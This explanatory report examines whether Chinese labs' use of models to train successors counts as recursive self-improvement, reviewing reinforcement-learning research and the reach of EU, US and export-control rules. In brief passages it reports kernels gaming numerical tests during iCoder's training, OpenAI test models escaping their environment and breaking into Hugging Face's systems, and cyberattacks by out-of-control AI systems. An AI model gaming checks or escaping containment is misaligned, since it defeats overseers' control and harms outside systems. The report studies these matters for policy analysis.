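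The best-documented case of an AI directing training comes from outside the three companies. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the National University of Singapore and two other organisations had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lead the training of iCoder-27B, a model for designing circuits and writing GPU kernels. According to 机器之心's *AI到底能不能自己造AI？* (2026), the agent started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and looked for tasks that Qwen failed in all four tries but DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved at least once in four. It fine-tuned the Qwen model on 28,952 of DeepSeek's verified solutions, and later ran reinforcement learning (RL) on 13,212 tasks. On one kernel test, the number of correct solutions rose from 28 to 74.

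The agent also redesigned the training objective when, in one stage, the model began repeating its reasoning without ever delivering code. Later, some kernels passed the numerical tests without doing the required computation, so the agent rewarded only kernels that did it. People supplied the goal, the resource limits, written procedures, trusted checkers and one of the main research ideas.

The team's work is an example of AI improving AI, but no model in it improved itself, even though the paper has "recursive" in its title. GPT-5.6 Sol, an American model, directed the experiments, which used a DeepSeek model as the teacher to train an Alibaba model. The result was a specialist much smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not take over GPT-5.6 Sol's role as experimenter.

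### The argument in four premises

The case for calling the Chinese pipelines recursive self-improvement runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier models do work in training later ones that people used to do.
2. This work gives the later models abilities they would not otherwise have.
3. The improvement comes from the models, not from people, outside data or extra computing power.
4. A better model does this work better, so each round strengthens the next.

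The first premise is true, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all document it at length. The other three premises are harder to establish.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

RL makes a model more likely to answer correctly. Researchers disagree about whether it can teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only to solve more reliably those it could already solve sometimes.

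Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model gets right with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL raises the chance per try to 50 percent, the single-try score improves greatly, but the 256-try score can rise only from 92 percent to nearly 100.

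The researchers compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, to versions trained with RL on mathematics. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for problems with images. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them over tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percent ahead at 128 tries. In one of the team's training runs, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

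Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one 23 percent of the time in 256 tries. To check, the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest ones it answered, and the RL model to 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are nearly impossible there because a program must pass a full set of software tests.

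Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at finding good solutions its base model could already reach, but adds no new ones and loses some. A distilled model scored well above its base model however many tries each was given, because its teacher had supplied new ways of reasoning. If this holds for DeepSeek's much larger models, the second premise is false for RL alone, and most of R1-Zero's ability was already in DeepSeek-V3-Base.

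One reply is that the RL runs were too short or explored too little. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per question. Another 134 hours of the same training raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts per question, the score reached 63.0 after 174 hours, and the programming score rose from 52.0 to 54.2. The plateau was evidently not a hard limit, but the gains are small. They are also gains in accuracy on a single try, so they don't answer the objection about many tries.

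Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) answer it more directly in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@256 falls during ordinary RL, but argue that the fall hides real gains. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts. It will almost certainly solve that problem within 256 tries, so more training on it cannot widen the range of problems the model can solve. The extra training only makes the model's answers less varied, and the model loses the ability to solve other problems. Tracking individual problems, they found some that the trained model could solve after the base model had failed 256 times, but more that the base model could solve and the trained model could not.

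Chen and colleagues then put most of the training weight on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Because GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails, they penalised the wrong answers, which pushes the model towards untried approaches. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved.

| Training | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
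|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Weight on failed problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

On AIME 2025, the three figures for 256 tries are 16, 14 and 19 questions out of 30. A difference of three questions is suggestive at best. Some of the newly solved "unsolvable" problems may also have been solvable by the base model already, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time.

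Other work from 2026 is similarly divided. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given up to 64 tries, the model solved all of them without RL. But when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which the paper counts as a modest gain in real reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where RL can settle on a common wrong approach before sampling the right one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that RL changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

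Agents may be different, because a search can give the model information it could not guess in any number of tries. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 search questions. In the harder half, the model had to use the result of one search to make the next, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Given 64 tries at each of 100 new questions of this kind, the base model solved 77 and the RL model 81. A copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved 73. The mathematics score stayed at 84, though the training included no mathematics.

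This result is the closest to what DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their practice environments, but it rests on very few questions. RL gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

The 2026 paper *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It points out that the chance of finishing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, and at 90 percent it succeeds about once in eight. RL on shorter problems might therefore make the steps more reliable without teaching new ones, and the model could still go on to solve the long problem in a practical number of attempts. Someone who needs the problem solved would call that a new ability. It also matters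 for self-training, because the model can now produce correct solutions for its successor to learn from.

So the second premise is partly true. RL mostly makes existing ability reliable, and it can extend ability somewhat when developers direct it at problems the model still fails. In these experiments, the surest way to add ability was to use a teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models worked solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of their ability, then ran RL, and repeated this for three rounds. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

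### Gains from random rewards

If RL mostly brings out abilities a model already has, a bad reward might work nearly as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards did so for some Qwen models. Even rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 24.1 points, not far short of the gain from correct rewards.

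Part of the gain comes from how the researchers measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this and several other RL papers understate what their models could do before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, gives the two starting scores for this model as 49.4 and 64.3 percent. Measured from the higher score, random rewards would add about 6 points instead of 21, and correct rewards about 14 instead of 29. Much of the original improvement may therefore have been the model learning to put its answer where the grading program looks for it.

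There are three competing explanations for the rest. The first is that GRPO limits each update in a way that holds back rare tokens but hardly affects common ones, so random updates could favour whatever the model already tends to do. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* adopts this explanation. For Qwen2.5-Math, that habit was reasoning in computer code, and its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without.

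The second explanation is memorization. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60 percent of the text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model had apparently been trained on many of the questions, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's own report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination. Memorization would also explain why the gains from uninformative rewards shrank to between −0.4 and 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a contest too recent to be in the model's training data.

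Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They favour the third explanation, that the model must already have an ability it doesn't yet use. They compared two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of general base training and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding selected, task-focused text. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5, and the best run took the later checkpoint from 13.5 to 80 percent. Most runs gained far less, so random rewards can't replace a real check.

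Given these results, an improvement in a Qwen model after RL doesn't prove that the reward, the tasks or the judge taught it anything. The problem is worse when a model runs its own experiments. If it tries ten reward schemes on copies of a Qwen model and all ten raise the score, it may credit each scheme with a gain that almost any training would have produced, and base the next round on that mistake. The published results concern the Qwen2.5 generation, and newer models may behave differently, but a control run with random rewards would help catch this mistake and take little extra compute. Alibaba hasn't said whether Qwen3.8-Max ran one.

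### Where new information comes from

The third premise is that the improvement comes from the models. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so whatever a model gains from them must come from its earlier training and from the questions. A real check adds information that was not in the model. If a model gets a problem right one time in eight, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives about 0.54 bits of information on average. That is tiny compared with the length of the attempt, but it adds up over millions of attempts.

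Running code tells a model more than whether its answer passed. When V3.2 trained on bugs from GitHub, the error messages depended on how other people had written their programs, which the model could not have worked out from its own weights. Search results and measured kernel speeds also provide outside information, but K2's simulated tools do not, because another language model makes up their replies.

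Mathematics complicates this because, as Mao and colleagues point out, a well-posed problem already determines its answer, so a solution strictly adds no information. The model just lacks a way to compute the answer. With fixed rules and enough computing power, a system could in principle improve a great deal without any new facts, as Go programs did by playing against themselves. But a model can't derive an airline's refund policy this way, however long it reasons.

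A model that judges itself falls between the two. It brings in no new facts, but it may still draw out something useful. In one experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each training question 64 times and was then rewarded for agreeing with its most common answer. It gained 27.1 points, nearly as much as when it was trained on correct answers. This works when the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake. If it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the vote will usually pick the wrong one, and training will reinforce the mistake.

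DeepSeek-V4's judge uses some human annotations, but they help less the more a task differs from those they cover. The third premise, as stated, is therefore false for the gains with the strongest evidence, which came from models working with tests, reference answers and other people's software. It is closest to true for creative writing and advice, where the evidence of improvement is weakest.

### Whether the gains compound

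Researchers could test for compounding with a fairly simple experiment. They would have an older model do the work of training one successor and a newer model do it for another, with the same people, computing power and outside data, and then compare the two successors. If the newer model produced the better one, they would repeat the experiment with that successor doing the training work.

How far self-improvement goes depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a measure of ability that has no maximum, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never passes 50, so a process can be real self-improvement for several rounds and still level off. If r is above 1, the gains grow without limit.

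None of the three companies has published such a test. R1's later stages brought smaller and smaller gains on hard programming problems, but this is weak evidence of diminishing returns because the stages did different jobs. V4.1-Flash's gains over V4-Pro in software engineering are better evidence for compounding, because DeepSeek's models had helped to build the data and environments behind those gains. But that is only one step, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much human work or computing power went into it.

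Release dates are a cruder test, but they are public. Sixteen months passed between DeepSeek's V3 and V4, and twelve between Moonshot's K2 and K3. Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max in May, August and November 2026, a fast but steady pace. DeepSeek's releases came closer together during 2026, in April, July, September and October, though two of these were updates to existing models. None of this looks like runaway acceleration, and a company can release more often by changing less each time.

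The computing power used for training also grew. V4-Pro's base training took about three times as many operations as V3's, and K3's took an estimated three to nine times as many as K2's. That increase should have produced better models even if earlier models had contributed nothing.

Chips can also limit how much automation speeds things up. If a round takes 10 days of planning by engineers and 20 days of training on the chips, a model that plans instantly cuts it from 30 days to 20. Even a much cleverer model can't shorten it further unless it finds experiments that use less computing power or gets more out of the chips. Alibaba's models have got somewhat more out of its chips by making kernels and inference faster. But Alibaba still plans to make its next models two to four times as large, and DeepSeek has a system for pausing agents when it takes their chips away, which suggests that it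 doesn't have chips to spare.

Comparing DeepSeek with the leading laboratories gives only limited evidence of whether its gains are compounding. In April 2026 *DeepSeek-V4* put V4-Pro slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests and ahead of their predecessors, and estimated that DeepSeek trailed the frontier by about three to six months. If only DeepSeek's gains were compounding, it should catch up and then pull ahead. But the American companies also use their models to build new ones, so a steady gap could mean that gains are compounding at all of the companies or at none of them. Even a shrinking gap could have another cause, because following is easier than leading when the leader's products are on sale and many of its methods are known.

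The fourth premise therefore remains unproven. The evidence fits both ordinary progress with growing budgets and an early stage of compounding that is still too weak to detect.

### Three ways to read the evidence

People who call this recursive self-improvement can point to how quickly models have taken over work from people. In January 2025 models wrote solutions to questions that people had chosen. By September 2026, if Alibaba's account is right, a model was designing the experiments. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, said in March 2026 that there was already a practical path to "self-evolution" and that it would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, Chow reports. On this view, the remaining human role resembles that of a board of directors, which sets goals and budgets but doesn't do the company's research. Proponents can also argue that it doesn't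 matter much that the information comes from tests and compilers, because human scientists learn from experiments too.

People who see this as ordinary engineering have a good precedent. Programmers have used existing compilers to build better ones for decades, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on old ones. Each generation of tools helped make the next, and progress was rapid, but it always depended on people, money and factories. Much of the evidence on RL supports this reading. The base model, which takes most of the computing power, seems to determine most of what RL can bring out, and outside checks account for much of the rest. On this reading, a model that writes a million practice tasks is a very productive tool. The comparison is weak because Qwen3.8-Max and the agent behind iCoder proposed the next experiment, which a compiler never does.

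Others think the difference between the two is a matter of degree. A survey by Haoyan Yang, Jiawei Zhou and others, which 机器之心 summarised in June 2026, treats self-improvement as a loop of getting data, selecting it, training on it and refining answers, with automatic evaluation throughout. A developer can hand any part of this loop to a model, wholly or partly. The survey also lists ways the loop can fail, including faulty feedback and a shortage of good evaluation and supervision.

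Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, calls the likely result "lossy" self-improvement. He expects AI to become central to model development, but thinks that limits on data and computing power, and the difficulty of coordinating large projects, will keep reducing the gains. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 above 60 percent, though 机器之心 notes that he expected the first complete examples to be models well short of the frontier. iCoder, which appeared a few months later, nearly fits that description, but people still wrote its procedures and supplied its checkers.

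## What Western law can reach

After reading about Alibaba's 33 rounds, a regulator in Brussels or Washington might decide that no model should direct its own training without outside supervision. The regulator could act on any of five things: the company, the training, the finished model when it goes on sale abroad, the people who host and use copies of it, or the chips. Power over one of these doesn't bring power over the rest. For example, the United States can ban a model from its own government offices without slowing any work in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, or in Beijing, where Moonshot is.

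A government can compel a company to obey its laws if the company has assets, staff or customers on its territory. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is the most exposed of the three because its shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services around the world. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies that serve foreign customers mainly over the internet, so a foreign court would probably find little to seize.

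Politicians can also ask the companies for information directly. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to all three companies (Barbu, 2026, *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*). He requested documents on recursive self-improvement, asked about safeguards and off-switches, and asked whether the companies would accept inspections by a non-governmental body under a future treaty. The letters have no legal force, and Khanna admitted in them that full answers were unlikely.

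Western officials cannot enter a Chinese data centre or order a training run to stop. But a government can require developers to follow certain rules during training if they want to sell the model in its market, as the European Union does in its AI Act.

### Selling a model in Europe

The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading weights to a public download site counts as placing a model on the market, and the provider is the developer, not the site. Moonshot therefore became K3's provider in Europe when it put the weights on Hugging Face. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice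 can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and supply information to businesses that build on the model. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases the model, so that the AI Office has a contact within its jurisdiction.

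A provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

The Commission reads the licence condition strictly and treats both payment above a certain scale and separate commercial licences as disqualifying. V4.1-Flash's MIT licence and Qwen3.8-27B's Apache licence should qualify, and DeepSeek may also sell online access as long as people can still use the free version. Qwen3.8-Max's licence should fail because it has special terms for large hosting businesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro has Moonshot's own licence, so its status depends on whether that licence contains similar terms.

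A model loses the exemption entirely if it has "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the condition for this category or will meet it. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total a model will need before base training begins, so the notice can be due while a developer in Hangzhou is still training the model. The duty to assess and reduce risks also starts with base training, which is the closest European law comes to regulating the training itself.

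Nothing in the Act forbids using a model to train its successor or requires a permit for it. Recital 110 of the preamble does list models "training other models" among the risks that deserve attention. The Commission's template for the public summary also has a section on synthetic data, which covers what models generated it. Alibaba could therefore go ahead with something like its 33 rounds, but it might have to assess the risks and disclose that models generated some of the data.

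### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the Commission offers the usual formula of six operations per parameter per training token. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters should count. The formula puts V4-Pro just below the threshold if it counts the model's 49 billion active parameters, but gives 3.2 × 10²⁶ if it counts all 1.6 trillion.

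| Model | Active parameters | Base-training tokens | Base-training FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 34 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | up to 4.3 × 10²⁴ | at least 104 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | not disclosed | unknown | 17.5 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | not disclosed | unknown | 16 trillion |

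K3 would cross the threshold if Moonshot trained it on 16 trillion tokens, half a trillion more than it used for K2. Qwen3.8-Max would cross it with less than half of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Both models are very probably over the threshold. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after base training as part of the same model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's extra post-training adds to K3's total.

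V4-Pro is the borderline case, at 3 percent below the threshold before any post-training is counted. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so DeepSeek could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

### Counting the work that models do

Whether V4-Pro exceeds the compute threshold depends largely on how the Commission counts computing done by other models. Recital 111 of the Act includes "synthetic data generation" in the total. According to the European Commission, a developer that trains on private synthetic data must count the computing used to generate it, including any data it discarded. If a model generates 100 solutions and the developer keeps 10, the computing for all 100 counts. R1's training used this kind of filtering, called rejection sampling.

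V4-Pro is about 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP short of the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on one. A model of V4-Pro's size would therefore close the gap by generating 3 trillion tokens of private training text. Post-training that used 3 percent as much computing as the base run would also close it. For V3.2, DeepSeek had already used more than 10 percent as much computing on reinforcement learning (RL) as on base training.

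But the Commission also lets developers leave a good deal of computing out of the count. They need not include the computing used to train a reward model or a teacher model for distillation, or to run tests that don't make the model more capable. They can also exclude the computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since nobody could reliably tell that data from other public text.

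The exclusion for teacher models suits DeepSeek's methods well. For V4, DeepSeek ran RL on more than ten specialist models, then used them to teach the final one. It could argue that the compute used to train the specialists doesn't count toward the threshold, though the compute for the final distillation does. If it had run the same RL directly on the final model, all of that compute would count, which could put a model with the same skills over the threshold.

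V4.1-Flash is a clearer example of the problem. It beats V4-Pro at software engineering with less than half the base-training computation, and it learned from over 40 teacher models. Even if DeepSeek used 16 billion active parameters throughout, the model would have to generate and then train on about 44 trillion tokens of its own attempts to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. It is probably below that threshold, and if so, its MIT licence means that the lightest set of duties in the Act applies. DeepSeek's models did more of the work of training V4.1-Flash than V4-Pro, so in this case the duties become lighter as self-training increases.

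The Commission can correct this, because computing power only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A model also has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative. It could reasonably start with DeepSeek's report that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent tests. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

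The Commission also excludes computing that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads engineers to a better training method. Alibaba says that in its 33 rounds, a model drew the conclusions from the experiments. Read literally, the guidelines would require Alibaba to count an exploratory experiment if Qwen3.8-Max draws the conclusion, but not if an engineer does. The Commission probably didn't have this case in mind in July 2025, and it expects the list of exclusions to change.

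### Models that stay inside the company

Many of the models in these pipelines never reach the market, including the specialists behind V4. An experimental checkpoint that designs training runs would be another example. The Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) calls this a structural gap. The article followed an incident in which OpenAI models under internal test escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Those models arguably had no provider under the Act.

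Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, because they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others. A teacher model that helped train a model on sale in Europe might fit that description, although the wording more naturally covers a model such as an insurer's internal one for handling claims. For a Chinese teacher model, the Commission would also have to show a link to the European market, and the only obvious link is the student model.

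### European enforcement so far

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict market access and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Alibaba's annual revenue is well over $100 billion, so its maximum fine would exceed $3 billion. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025, including R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply.

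An amendment called the AI Omnibus has since delayed other parts of the Act, but the powers over general-purpose models started on time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that rules for high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Huxiu reports that the recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others from various regions, and that the Commission has not published the full list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could be on it.

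The publicly known enforcement concerns American companies. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*).

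Resources are one limit on enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the pace and funding of enforcement.

Getting information is also a problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI has customers, staff and regular contact with officials in Europe. If a training experiment went wrong at Moonshot and caused no damage outside the company, the AI Office would be even less likely to hear about it. The office runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but an employee in Beijing would take a considerable risk by using it.

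### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with work inside a laboratory. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. That last duty could cover a model that runs training experiments, even if the developer never releases it. As Huxiu points out, SB 53 also counts the computing used for later retraining.

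But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of base training to reach that, Qwen3.8-Max about 175 trillion and V4-Pro about 340 trillion. None of the three companies has disclosed using more than 45 trillion. The main duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. On the public figures, SB 53 covers none of their models, even if California could enforce it in Beijing.

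New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has the same basic threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if their computing cost more than $5 million. Under that wording, a Chinese model could have qualified because the model it learned from was large, which would matter if Anthropic is right about the use of Claude. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. Huxiu reports that a new Illinois safety law includes development among the activities that trigger it. However, the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on deployment.

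At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names six companies, all American, that have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines the legislation that deals most directly with automated training. It would place evaluators inside laboratories, let the government block risky training runs, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An American statute could impose this wait on Moonshot only as a condition of doing business in the United States, and officials would have no good way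 to check that Moonshot had waited.

The wait would also shrink the American lead if only American companies observed it. DeepSeek estimated that lead at three to six months in April 2026. A delay of two to three months would use up between a third and all of it if the American developer made no other progress in the meantime. The real loss would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model. But the wait would apply again to each much stronger model, so the losses could add up.

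| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it regulate automated training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Indirectly, by counting some of the computing and requiring risk assessments and a data summary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million | Indirectly, through the risks of internal use |
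| White House accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Not specifically |
| Amodei's proposals | Frontier developers, if Congress adopts them | Yes, through a waiting period and a power to block training |

### Copies, hosts and users

Other American measures deal with the models' users. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems. A pending bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the ban to all models from countries the United States classes as adversaries, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

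Private companies may still use whichever models they like. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the release of K3 in July set off a debate in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models. A joint report from two House committees in November did not recommend a general ban. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

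They want the list because copies are hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress is paying $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held over 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026.

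European law places few obligations on people who make such derivatives. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If outsiders don't know the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning rarely uses that much computation, so nearly all derivatives fall below the limit. A recall order could make Alibaba take down the official Qwen pages, but it would not remove existing copies.

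Governments can restrict the largest models more easily than small ones. Most customers rent Kimi K3.1 Pro from cloud companies, which regulators can identify and sanction. A government could keep K3.1 Pro mostly out of its economy by ordering a few dozen hosts to stop offering it. That order would not stop people from using Qwen3.8-27B on their own laptops.

Many European customers would oppose such an order. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software, and that Lindy, an American software company, cut the cost of running its models by about 95 percent when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. EU agencies are themselves testing Chinese models on secure systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*).

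A Chinese developer could also withdraw from the European market. If its terms clearly exclude use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there becomes the provider instead, and has to answer for training it didn't do and whose records it has never seen. Few companies would accept that for a model with systemic risk, so a developer that withdraws to avoid the paperwork would probably lose its large European customers.

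### Chips

Export controls are the only Western measure that can slow training inside China. They limit computing power whether a model or engineers direct the training run. They apply to chip sellers and, since 19 November 2026, to many of the data centres that rent chips out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new American rule, which requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before the rule, a Chinese developer that couldn't import Nvidia chips could often rent them abroad.

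Moonshot seems to depend on such rentals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to them. It isn't clear that Moonshot will lose all access, because the rule allows for licences.

China's own production of AI chips is still small. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million on the American side. He adds that leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have all publicly called the chip shortage a major constraint.

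Even so, domestic chips are taking over some of the training and serving of models. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips, but doesn't give the share of training they handle. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already carry substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash.

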